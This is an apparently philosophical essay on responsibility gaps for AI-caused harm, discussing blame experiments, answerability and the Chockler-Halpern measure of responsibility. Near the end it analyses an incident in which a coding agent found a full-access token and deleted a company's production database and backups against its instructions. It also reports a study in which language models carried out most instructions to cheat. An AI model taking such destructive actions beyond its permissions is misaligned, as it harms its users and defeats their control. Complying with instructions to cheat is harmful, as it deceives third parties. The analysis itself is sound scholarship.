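
Danaher expects people to look mainly for a human culprit. Experiments suggest that many are also willing to blame the machine.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers into a questionnaire. They recruited 398 people online and analysed the answers of 307 (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Everyone read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and a pilot who bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and for others it was an AI system called EMEX2. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

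Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, but still rated it above the middle of the scale on average, though not clearly so in Japan. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations in the three countries, which psychologists count as a medium-sized effect. Even then, they held him less responsible than the human pilot who had dropped the bomb himself. The average responsibility rating for the general and pilot together was about the same in both versions.

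People seem to have divided a roughly fixed amount of responsibility, giving the general more of it when the pilot was a machine. This fits Danaher's view that people want someone to answer for a harm. But Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, not punishment. Their story also involved a deliberate war crime, so the results may not apply to an accident like the taxi's.

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,559 participants in two studies about punishing automated agents. Participants wanted to punish the agents even though they did not think the agents had any mental state. They also doubted that punishment would deter anything or achieve retribution, and they were unwilling to let the agents hold assets, which a fine would require. People therefore seem to want punishment even when they doubt it would achieve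 its aims, which gives some support to Kraaijeveld's view that the wish to punish is a poor guide to action.

A company could exploit people's tendency to blame robots. Danaher cites an experiment in which people blamed a delivery robot less when it explained what it was doing, and another in which people held robots more responsible the more human they looked. Neither feature affects whether a robot deserves blame. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid criticism could build a humanlike robot that explained nothing, so that customers would be angry with the robot instead.

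### Whether people take less care

In a true responsibility gap, people escape blame because they took reasonable care, so a developer who wants to avoid blame still has to be careful. The worry that such gaps will make people careless is therefore weaker than it looks. The danger comes from careless people who escape blame because nobody can tell them apart from careful ones.

Suppose proper testing costs a company $100,000, and the company would lose $1 million if it caused an accident and investigators found that it had skipped the tests. If skipping the tests carries a 20% chance of that loss, it costs $200,000 on average, so testing is cheaper. If the system is so opaque that the chance falls to 5%, skipping the tests costs only $50,000 on average, and the company saves money by being careless. The rule about blame is the same in both cases, but the evidence is worse in the second, so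 better records could restore the company's reason to test.

But a manager may also choose a machine because it makes blame less likely, a reason unrelated to how well the machine works. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, who found that superiors could avoid more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than to a person.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. In the first study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totalled 35 points, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which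 they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
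| A program that pursued a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 participants, people in the delegation groups could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and they were honest at almost the same rates. Only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, which may make the last figure look worse than it is. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

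Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating, because they can then avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit, for example, never has to write "if I roll a one, report a six". This cannot be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell among people who had to write exact rules, which the researchers had not expected.

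None of these participants was in a responsibility gap. Someone who set the dial to "maximize profit" controlled the setting, could easily foresee the result and kept the money, so she was to blame for the cheating. The researchers also did not vary whether anyone could catch or punish her. Their results show that people take advantage of a vague instruction even when it gives them a poor excuse. They may well do the same with the better excuses that a complex AI system offers, but testing that would require a different experiment.

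In later studies in the same paper, which bear more directly on what happens when a machine replaces a person, participants wrote instructions for human assistants and for language models. In the die game, they were about as likely to ask a person to cheat as to ask a model, but the human assistants often refused, even though refusing cost them money. In the die game and a similar game about declaring income for tax, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die game and about 60% in the tax game.

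Those models are now old, and they cheated less when the instructions ended with an explicit ban. But the comparison suggests that a human assistant can be a check on a dishonest manager, because she has her own conscience and may have to share the blame. A company that replaces her with obedient software loses that check even if the manager is still fully to blame, and discussions of blame can miss this loss.

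Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is machines that pose more risk than is morally acceptable. If they are right, regulators can insist on safer machines without first settling who would be to blame for an accident.

### What blame expresses

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more optimistic and challenges the pessimists to say exactly when gaps occur and why they would be bad. This is difficult because an unsatisfied wish to punish may be a reason to calm people down rather than to find a culprit, and regulators can make companies careful whether or not anyone is guilty.

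Blame might still matter because of what it expresses. If a man knocks someone down in the street and the bystanders shrug, they treat the victim as someone others are free to knock down. If they blame the man, they affirm that he broke a rule that protects everyone. Sparrow relies on a similar idea when he says that respect for an enemy requires that someone be responsible for killing him. Philosophers call feelings such as resentment and indignation reactive attitudes, and *Responsibility gaps and technology* identifies their significance as a key question still in dispute.

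On this view, a true gap may matter less than it seems. Nobody showed contempt for the man whose hip the taxi broke, so blaming no one does not imply that he doesn't count. Kneer and Christen's participants judged the bombing just as wrong when a machine carried it out, which suggests that people can uphold a rule even when no person has directly broken it. A company can also affirm the rule by apologising, explaining what happened and taking its cars off the road until it has fixed the fault, but it would show contempt if it blamed the algorithm and carried on as before.

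The worry is more serious when machines take over acts that were crimes when people did them. A pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers wrongs them, and his trial makes that public. If machines did most of the bombing and inquiries kept finding no one to blame, people might come to see such deaths the way they see storm damage. Kneer and Christen raise a similar possibility, that people could become less inclined to punish even those who deserve it. A single questionnaire cannot show whether attitudes would change like this.

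In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne (2025) argues against Königs that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The word "gap" implies that something that ought to be there is missing. But Königs could speak of blameless harms instead and still ask whether it matters that no one is to blame.

Some critics would drop the word "responsibility" because it suggests one person calling another to account, whereas an AI system involves many people who owe one another different things. They prefer narrower questions. After an attack by an autonomous weapon, for example, they would ask whether the supervising officer had a duty to prevent it, whether careful supervision excuses her, whether the manufacturer owes compensation, and whether it should have warned the army. They argue that each question has an answer once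 investigators know the facts, so there is no gap. On this view, people think they see one because they treat the machine as an agent and then notice that it cannot take the blame.

These are better questions than "who is responsible?", and they continue what Hart began when he separated the senses of the word. But even if every question has an answer, there may be no one to blame for the killing, because the officer, the manufacturer and everyone else may each have a good excuse. People can use more precise terms to identify what is missing, but they still have to decide whether it matters.

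### Gaps that might be welcome

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that people should welcome some gaps, because machines can relieve them of tragic choices. He calls a choice tragic when it involves moral obligations that no decision can reconcile. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator has to fail one of them. Even if she chooses well, she may regret it for the rest of her life. Danaher thinks such choices are common, especially for public bodies that divide scarce money between services such as health and education.

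Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People may deceive themselves into thinking the choice is not tragic. They may make the choice and accept responsibility, but then others may blame them unfairly for a decision that had no right answer. Or they may hand the choice to someone else, who then carries the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare other users from traumatic material by looking at it themselves. A machine can decide without suffering, but Danaher thinks handing the choice to one brings relief only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome. Otherwise, the guilt and blame return to whoever handed over the choice.

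Danaher attaches several conditions to delegating tragic choices to machines. The choice must really be tragic, and people should discuss openly beforehand whether it is. They must be confident that the machine is reliable and that it deals with the moral trade-offs. They should not delegate so often that they lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves. The argument also assumes that the machine cannot suffer over the choice as a person would. If delegation leads to serious unexpected harm, he suggests that a social insurance fund could compensate the victims.

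The requirement of open discussion matters because the argument is easy to abuse. Rubel, Castro and Pham call it "agency laundering" when someone hides their part in an outcome by handing the decision to something else. Their example is Facebook, which denied responsibility for antisemitic advertising categories by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm, although it controlled the algorithm and profited from the advertisements. Danaher agrees that people could escape blame by passing off an ordinary decision as a tragic one.

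The most damaging objection, which applies even to honest people, is the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's argument that delegating a decision does not reduce a person's responsibility for the result. Danaher illustrates this with hospital managers who must divide a budget between treatments. If they would be responsible for dividing it themselves, it is unclear why they should be less responsible after choosing a machine to do it.

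Danaher replies that people can be blameless for delegating a choice even when they would be to blame for making it themselves. Two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide a field may sensibly send the dispute to an arbitrator, whose decision is then separate from theirs. He also argues that it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for a tragic choice.

This last point weakens his own case. If nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, then neither does the doctor with one ventilator, and she doesn't need a machine to free her from blame. A machine might still spare her the guilt, but so might colleagues who understood that she had no good option.

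The comparison with the arbitrator is also imperfect, because an arbitrator can tell the farmers why he drew the line where he did. Danaher accepts that a machine for tragic choices may sometimes need to be opaque, because if its designers have to write down how much each obligation counts, they face the tragic choice themselves. The makers of software that predicts reoffending faced this problem when it emerged that no system could satisfy every standard of fairness at once. But if nobody can see how a machine weighs the obligations, it is hard to be confident that it weighs them properly, which is one of Danaher's own conditions. A family whose father does not get the ventilator would have no one to blame and no way to find out why the machine chose the other patient.

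## Answering for harm without being at fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Suppose he was sober and alert, kept to the speed limit and had no time to brake. Most people would still expect him to feel worse than a passer-by who saw the accident. Williams called this feeling agent-regret, a sorrow that includes wishing one's own actions had not led to the death. Friends would rightly tell the driver that it wasn't his fault, but they might be disturbed if he agreed at once and went on with his deliveries.

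Some philosophers take this driver as a model for the people who make and use autonomous systems. They accept that sometimes nobody is to blame for a harm, but argue that somebody must still answer for it.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read chest scans, and its radiologists look only at the scans the system flags. The hospital first tested the system on 20,000 of its own past scans, and the system missed fewer tumours than the radiologists had. The hospital has rechecked a sample of scans every week since. The system then clears the scan of a woman who has a small tumour, and another scan finds it ten months later, after the cancer has spread. An independent inquiry concludes that the hospital and the developer did everything anyone could reasonably ask, but the woman still wants to hear from the hospital.

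### What remains without blame

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He draws on the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker, who distinguish three kinds of responsibility, which *Owning Decisions* calls "faces". Attributability means that an action expresses the person's character or values. Answerability means that others can ask for her reasons and so assess her judgement. Accountability, in a narrower sense than Bovens's, means that others may respond to her misconduct with blame or sanctions. It normally requires knowledge and control, so she may not be accountable for a harm that nobody could foresee or control, but may still be responsible in the other two senses.

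Danaher summarises Tigard's case as two possibilities. If the harm traces back to a human being, people can hold that person responsible. If it does not, and machines are not fitting targets for blame, then the demand for a culprit was a mistake and nothing is missing. This seems to overlook that a demand can be legitimate even when nobody can meet it. When a firm goes bankrupt, its creditors still have a real claim even though nobody can pay them. The woman has lost something too, because if a radiologist had cleared her scan, she could have asked him what he saw.

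Tigard is more persuasive when he treats responsibility as a flexible practice. The woman can't fairly blame the hospital's medical director, but she can ask why the hospital let a machine clear scans alone instead of having a radiologist glance at each one. Shoemaker counts people as answerable if they could in principle give reasons for doing one thing instead of another, and the director has good reasons. The decision may also show what the hospital values. If it bought the system mainly to cut salaries and was lucky that the system worked well, the woman could criticise its priorities without blaming it for her tumour.

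None of this explains why the system missed this particular tumour. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) proposes designing some devices, such as robotic assistants, to recognise and respond when people want answers. He concedes that a machine cannot be truly answerable, because it does not have reasons as people do. A scanner that reported "the shadow was too faint to flag" would give the woman useful information about a cause, but nobody would have justified the miss to her.

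Critics want more detail about how Tigard's flexible practices would work. *Mele's Digital Zygote* quotes his suggestion that people can repair accountability through "retrospective measures" towards designers, programmers or users, and asks how anyone would ensure that these measures track harm attributable to the neural network. It adds that fixing a network after it fails does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products. *Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people hold one another responsible despite frequent gaps in knowledge and control, but objects that he does not say what justifies this. It finds a justification in the work of Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who argue that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. For example, a medical director who expects patients to ask why she trusted a system has a reason to examine it before she buys it.

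### Kiener's argument from the lorry driver

Tigard thinks some responsibility remains when no one can be blamed. Kiener (2025) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that so much responsibility remains that people will struggle to use it all.

Kiener proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. She need not have been at fault, controlled the outcome or foreseen it. He calls this strict moral answerability. The lorry driver is answerable in this sense because he caused the child's death and, like everyone who drives, he had an obligation to guard against hitting people.

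The argument begins with Gardner's claim that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. Suppose a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but stays at home because of an emergency. He was justified in staying, but he now has a reason to do the next best thing, which might be to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Kiener extends this to the driver, who took every reasonable precaution to keep people safe, but a child still died.

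Kiener works out the next best thing for the driver by asking what the driver must not do. He must not tell the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, because that would be callous and would harm them further by showing them disrespect. He can avoid this by acknowledging his part, explaining what happened from his point of view and assuring them that he was taking care. Kiener concludes that the parents are entitled to demand such an answer and that the driver owes it to them. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what people expect after an accident and does not claim to have proved it.

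Shoemaker disagrees that the driver is answerable. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and that the driver neither endorsed hitting a pedestrian nor has any reason to drive differently in future.

The weakest step in Kiener's argument is the one from the father to the driver. The father failed to do something he had a reason to do, but the driver met his obligation to take care, so Kiener has to count the bad result itself as a kind of failure. A critic could reply that the accident gives the driver a new duty of decency, which is not a form of responsibility for the child's death. Kiener thinks his argument holds whether the duty is old or new. His better reply is that the parents may still want to hear from the driver after learning every fact from someone else, and that he would still owe them an answer. A passer-by should help the parents too, but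 they could not ask him to answer for the death.

This duty differs from strict liability in law, which holds a person liable even if he proves he took care. The driver can avoid blame by proving he took care, but he still has to speak to the parents.

### Too many people to ask

An autonomous lorry has no single driver, so Kiener asks who takes the driver's place. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan, the car's owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because each helped cause it and had an obligation to guard against accidents.

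Kiener rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people are involved. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither can use the other's shot as an excuse. When each person contributes only part of the cause, he allows that their duties to answer may differ in strength, and that it may be right to approach the person with the greater responsibility first. But a person is either answerable or not, and even a tiny contribution is enough. If someone's faulty backup system would have caused the crash but never came into operation, that person did not contribute to the crash and is not answerable for it.

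Suppose the tumour in the hospital case was hard to see partly because the hospital uses a low radiation dose, a sensible choice that protects patients. Engineers trained the network, a testing team approved it, the regulator's staff licensed it, and the hospital's managers and radiographers put it into use. Kiener says that everyone involved in developing and using an AI system shares a general obligation to guard against its usual risks, and that each also has duties specific to their job. The woman could therefore ask any of them for an answer. Some may need only a few sentences to say what they did, what care they took and that they take what happened to her seriously.

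Kiener thinks this abundance creates a dilemma. In practice, nobody can hold so many people to account, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. Singling people out seems less unjust when they are asked to explain than when they are blamed. It would be wrong to punish one engineer out of fifty equally innocent ones, but explaining her work would be only a small burden. A more likely problem is that the woman receives fifty letters, each accurate about one person's small part, and still does not understand why nobody found her tumour.

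Kiener's argument still depends on some foresight. The hospital need not have foreseen this patient's missed tumour, but its staff had an obligation to guard against missed tumours because everyone knows that they happen. People can hardly have an obligation to guard against a type of harm that no one has ever thought of. If an AI agent caused such a harm, it would be unclear whether anyone met Kiener's condition. Describing the harm more broadly has the same drawback as in tracing, because almost everyone could then be answerable for almost everything. Kiener claims only that his condition is sufficient for answerability, so he can allow that people may be answerable for other reasons.

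### Goetze on moral entanglement

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) starts from cases where one person answers for what someone else did. At a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but everyone expects them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, people would think they had misunderstood something about being parents. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility. Dog owners have it when their dog bites someone, and an employee may feel it when her company pollutes a river.

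Goetze explains these cases by what he calls moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. The parents' past choices helped shape the child, although the child acted alone. Goetze treats the lorry driver as entangled with his own past self, because the driver cannot help wondering what he might have done differently. An entangled person has reason to take on some of the duties a culpable person would have. If the tie is central to who she is, as parenthood often is, those reasons can amount to an obligation. Weaker ties, such as nationality, may give her some reason to respond but not an obligation.

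Goetze argues that computing professionals are entangled with their systems in two ways. They choose the training data, decide what the system is rewarded for and judge when its training is complete, so their intentions shape how it behaves even when nobody wrote its rules. They are also usually best placed to anticipate harm and correct the system afterwards, which gives their profession a special duty to respond. Goetze extends the argument to the people who deploy a system, because they determine its inputs.

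Goetze's view requires more action from the hospital than Kiener's does. The staff and the developer should explain themselves to the woman and apologise, but they should also help her, for example by speeding up her treatment or offering compensation. The engineers should look for the weakness that made the system miss her tumour and review how they test for such weaknesses. The hospital might also recheck other scans the system cleared, since other patients could have the same kind of tumour and not know it.

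The theory is less convincing about why they owe all this. Goetze ties the strength of the duty to how important the connection is to a person's identity. An engineer who loves her work would then owe the woman more than a colleague who sees it as a way to pay the rent. That seems unfair to the engineer, and her feelings about her work seem irrelevant to what the woman is owed. The appeal to unclear boundaries has a similar problem. If the inquiry establishes exactly who did what, the boundaries become clearer, but the hospital's duty to respond does not seem to weaken. Kiener's appeal to the obligations people already had avoids both problems.

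Goetze's account better handles cases where the person answering for the harm had no part in causing it. Suppose the hospital appoints a new medical director after the missed scan. She did not contribute to the harm, so she does not meet Kiener's condition, but it would be strange for her to send the woman to her predecessor. On Goetze's account, she can apologise because she now belongs to the organisation and speaks for it.

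### Stepping forward

The parents in Goetze's example take responsibility without waiting for someone to prove that they are responsible. Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch argue that people can sometimes make themselves responsible by declaring that they are. Critics object that a declaration cannot create responsibility from nothing. Announcing that I am responsible for an earthquake, for example, does not make me responsible for it. Kiener replies that people who caused a harm they had an obligation to guard against are already answerable for it, so the declaration only permits others to direct their questions to the person who has come forward. Nobody can then complain that they singled her out unjustly.

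This is a practical answer to Kiener's dilemma. If the medical director tells the woman, "I decided to use this system, and I will find out what you want to know," the woman has one person to talk to instead of fifty. The director then has to gather explanations from the developer, the testers and her own staff, and will need enough authority to get them.

Medical writers have gone further. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, holds that the practitioners attending a patient should often take the blame even for unavoidable harms. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes that people share responsibility by taking it on themselves, and one of its cases is a radiologist who defers to a black box AI system. It borrows the word "responsibilisation" from Danaher, who used it for accepting the burden of a tragic choice, and applies it to choices that are hard because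 nobody can know enough.

Taking the blame seems riskier than taking on the duty to answer. If a radiologist tells the woman "this was my fault" when the inquiry has found that it was nobody's, he misleads her about what happened and may invite punishment he does not deserve. A hospital could also abuse the practice by encouraging junior staff to take the blame while the managers who chose the system avoid scrutiny. Someone who says she will answer for the decision can be truthful and leave the question of blame to the inquiry.

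### Whether this changes the subject

Matthias and Sparrow asked who could justly take the blame for a machine's act. A critic can say that Kiener and Goetze have answered an easier question. The woman may get an explanation, an apology and a new testing programme, but there is still nobody to blame. Goetze is especially open to this objection because he makes it against others. He says that strict liability "solves the wrong problem" and that those who would blame the computer are changing the subject. But he then grants that perhaps no human is to blame and offers duties of repair instead.

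Part of the disagreement is about words. As *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out, Sparrow is mainly concerned with whether a machine can deserve punishment, and Kiener with the obligation to explain and justify conduct. Both could be right about the same harm. But Kiener also argues that answerability is enough. Like Champagne, he holds that there is a gap only where something needed is missing, which is why nobody speaks of a responsibility gap for the movements of the planets. Once people can reliably get answers through a fair and workable system, he sees no further need for blame where an inquiry finds no fault. He challenges those who believe in the gap to say what that need would be.

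*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar position for people who oversee AI agents. It requires them to answer first, and exposes them to blame only if they can offer neither a justification nor an excuse. A justification shows that they did nothing wrong, while an excuse admits a wrong but shows that blame would be unfair. The hospital's answer to the woman would be a justification, because its system found more tumours than its radiologists had. If the inquiry had found that the hospital set the scanners wrongly because of a misprint in the manual, the answer would be an excuse.

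Putting the questions first clearly helps the woman, since staff who expect blame may say as little as possible. But Kiener's reply depends on a workable and fair system of answering, and his own dilemma is that nobody yet knows how to build one. His challenge is also easier to meet in war than in medicine. The families of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers might hear a full and honest account from the commander and still feel that someone should be blamed for such a killing. Whether they are right depends on whether blame is valuable in itself.

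In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) trace the dispute to an older one about resentment and blame. Philosophers used to assume that others may hold a person responsible only if she already is responsible, perhaps because she has free will. Many readers credit Peter Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* with reversing this order. On this reading, people are responsible because others are disposed to respond to them with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and no deeper fact has to make them responsible first.

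Oimann and Tollon sort seven writers by whether they put being responsible or holding people responsible first. Sparrow and Heather Roff put being responsible first, and conclude that there is a gap because nobody has the necessary control or knowledge. Danaher, Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich also put it first, but Oimann and Tollon count all three as sceptics about the responsibility gap. Danaher is in this group because he defines responsibility by a person's capacities, even though his retribution gap starts from people's wish to punish. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, who stresses that people are responsible to others, start from the practice of holding people responsible and deny that there is a gap. Oimann and Tollon found no one who starts from the practice and believes in the gap.

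This helps explain why the objection about changing the subject seems decisive to some people and beside the point to others. People who think responsibility depends on control will say the hospital is merely being considerate when it answers the woman, while those who think responsibility consists in what people demand of one another will say she is already holding the hospital responsible when she asks her question. Kiener's view does not fit neatly into either group. His condition depends on facts about what people caused and what they were obliged to prevent, but his evidence for it is how people would react to a driver who shrugged.

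Starting from people's reactions has a drawback, because people also blame machines, as Kneer and Christen found. If enough people resented the hospital's software, this approach might seem to imply that the software was responsible. Oimann and Tollon note the same difficulty with young children, who would not become responsible merely because most adults began to blame them. The usual reply is that a reaction counts only if it is fitting. Tigard could say that resentment does not fit the software because it cannot understand the woman's complaint or care about it, but that explanation appeals to the software's capacities, which were Sparrow's starting point.

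## Dividing responsibility among people, organisations and machines

People who agree on what makes someone responsible still have to divide responsibility when several people or companies contributed to the same harm. An AI agent may run on one company's model inside another company's tool, and send commands to a third company's servers on behalf of a customer who trusted all three. When something goes wrong, each company can blame the others.

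### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. A policy passes through so many offices that citizens cannot tell who made it. One official advises on part of it, another signs a colleague's draft, and each can truthfully say that the result would have been much the same without her.

Better records can let outsiders identify a culprit they could not otherwise find. But records don't help when they show only fifty small contributions to a death, none bad enough to justify blaming anyone for it.

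The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in her 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which describes it as one of four barriers to accountability. Programmers work in teams, reuse code that strangers wrote and sell products that run on other firms' hardware. A failure may come from how the parts fit together, even if each part works as its maker intended.

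She identifies three other barriers to accountability. People regard bugs as inevitable, so no particular bug seems to be anyone's fault. They also blame the computer and stop looking for the person who chose to rely on it. Finally, software companies claim ownership rights over their software, but their licences disclaim liability for what it does.

Nissenbaum believed someone could still be to blame despite these barriers. She thought people had let accountability weaken and could restore it, partly by agreeing on a standard of care for software. Investigators could then judge whether careful work would have caught a bug. She also wanted to keep accountability separate from compensation.

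Her complaint about bugs is harder to make against the developer of a language model, because the model's mistakes do not come from a line of code that a better programmer would have written differently. But the people who connect a model to other systems still write ordinary code and choose the model's permissions, and investigators can judge both by the usual standards.

### Measuring one party's part

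People often say that one person was more responsible for something than another. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives this a precise meaning, at least for causal responsibility.

On a simple view, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This view fails when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote changed the result, so on this view nobody caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore also count an act as a cause if it would have decided the outcome had some other facts been different, with further conditions to exclude acts that played no part.

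An act's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the act. If the act is not a cause, its degree is 0.

In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5. Any one of the remaining six could then reverse it, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six majority voters could reverse the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. The five who voted for the loser score 0. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter scores 1/501.

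The formula captures part of the problem of many hands, because a person's score falls as more people do the same thing than the outcome requires. But the scores add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and 6 in the 6–5 election, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is roughly the degree of responsibility a person should have expected her act to have, given what she knew, or should have known, beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Each had a one-in-ten chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor may be fully responsible, in this causal sense, for killing a patient with a drug, but bear little blame if he had no way of knowing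 about its side effects.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. An AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live records, on 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry). *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) draws on an interview with the founder, Jeremy Crane, and a statement from Jake Cooper, who runs PocketOS's cloud host, Railway.

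The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it found a mismatched login credential. It then deleted a storage volume at Railway, apparently to fix the mismatch. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held the production database and its backups.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent searched the user's machine and found an access token, a stored key that lets a program issue commands. The token gave full access to the account. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so users could undo them, but a deletion command from a program took effect at once.

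The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and for a time Crane believed three months of bookings were lost. Railway kept separate disaster backups and restored the data about half an hour after Cooper contacted Crane.

| Party | What it chose to do | What might have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model developer | Released a model that could guess at a fix and run a destructive command against its instructions | Training that made the model stop and ask more reliably |
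| Anysphere, the tool maker | Let the agent send the command without a person's approval | An approval step that the agent could not complete itself |
| Railway, the cloud host | Let programs delete live data and its backups immediately | The 48-hour delay that its dashboard already had |
| PocketOS, the customer | Left a full-access token where the agent could read it, and kept no recent backup elsewhere | A token with narrower access, or a separate backup |

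If each of these choices was necessary for the loss, changing any one would have prevented it. Then k is 0 for all four companies, each scores 1/(0 + 1) = 1, and the measure cannot rank them.

Whether every choice was necessary depends on how someone models the case. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there may be no single right model and thinks people should argue about which one fits the world better. Suppose PocketOS's staff approved every request from the agent without reading it. The missing approval step and the staff's habit would then each have been enough to let the command through. One of them would have to change before the other became decisive, so Anysphere's score would fall to 1/2, although Anysphere had done nothing differently. By the same reasoning, each of Kiener's two assassins would score 1/2 for a murder that either would have committed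 alone, but that score doesn't mean each bears half the blame.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and the alternatives open to them out of their account of responsibility. They point out that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima, but that judging him morally also requires asking what else he could have done. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), who study how people judge responsibility in groups, likewise note that causal responsibility does not automatically imply blame or legal responsibility.

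To compare the four companies, an investigator would need to know what each could have foreseen, how hard it would have been to take precautions, and what its role required. Railway does badly on the first two. It already delayed deletions for people who clicked the wrong button, so it knew that customers delete things by mistake, and it extended the delay to deletions by programs within days of the accident. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made it easy to create a token with more access than the work needed. Railway can argue that its customers' scripts had long relied on immediate deletion, but this is a weak reason for making deletion irreversible.

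PocketOS can defend its handling of the token better than its handling of the backups. According to the Australian Computer Society's *Gone in 9 seconds*, critics said that Crane had given the agent too much access, and he replied that the agent had found the token. He had also written explicit safety rules for it. But Railway had documented that it kept backups in the same volume as the data, and PocketOS, which holds other firms' bookings, should have known this. Crane didn't, and the most recent backup he could recover himself was three months old.

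The responsibility of Anysphere and Anthropic is harder to judge. Crane pointed out that Anysphere's published advice recommended human approval for sensitive operations, so the company knew about the danger. Anthropic must have known that its models sometimes ignore instructions, but press reports do not show whether better testing would have caught this failure. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*, had seen no statement from either company about its part.

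The degree of blame reflects some of what the four companies should have known, but how it ranks them depends on the harm in question. Suppose Railway should have estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that a given customer would lose its data this way, while PocketOS, which had a full-access token on a machine that an agent used, should have estimated its own chance at 1 in 100. For the loss at PocketOS, Railway's degree of blame is then 0.001 and PocketOS's is 0.01. But Railway made the same choice for all its customers. If it had 10,000 of them, it should have expected about ten such losses, while PocketOS put only itself and its own customers at risk.

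On the public evidence, the strongest complaint is against Railway, because it knew of the danger and could easily have removed it for every customer. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-access token. He was right about the token, but calling the AI "rogue" makes the computer a scapegoat, as Nissenbaum feared. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) quotes Crane, who blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems before making the connections safe. He may be right, but he also called the accident inevitable, as people do with bugs. Railway, unlike the industry as a whole, was able to explain why the deletion was immediate, and it did so.

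### A proof that the shares cannot add up

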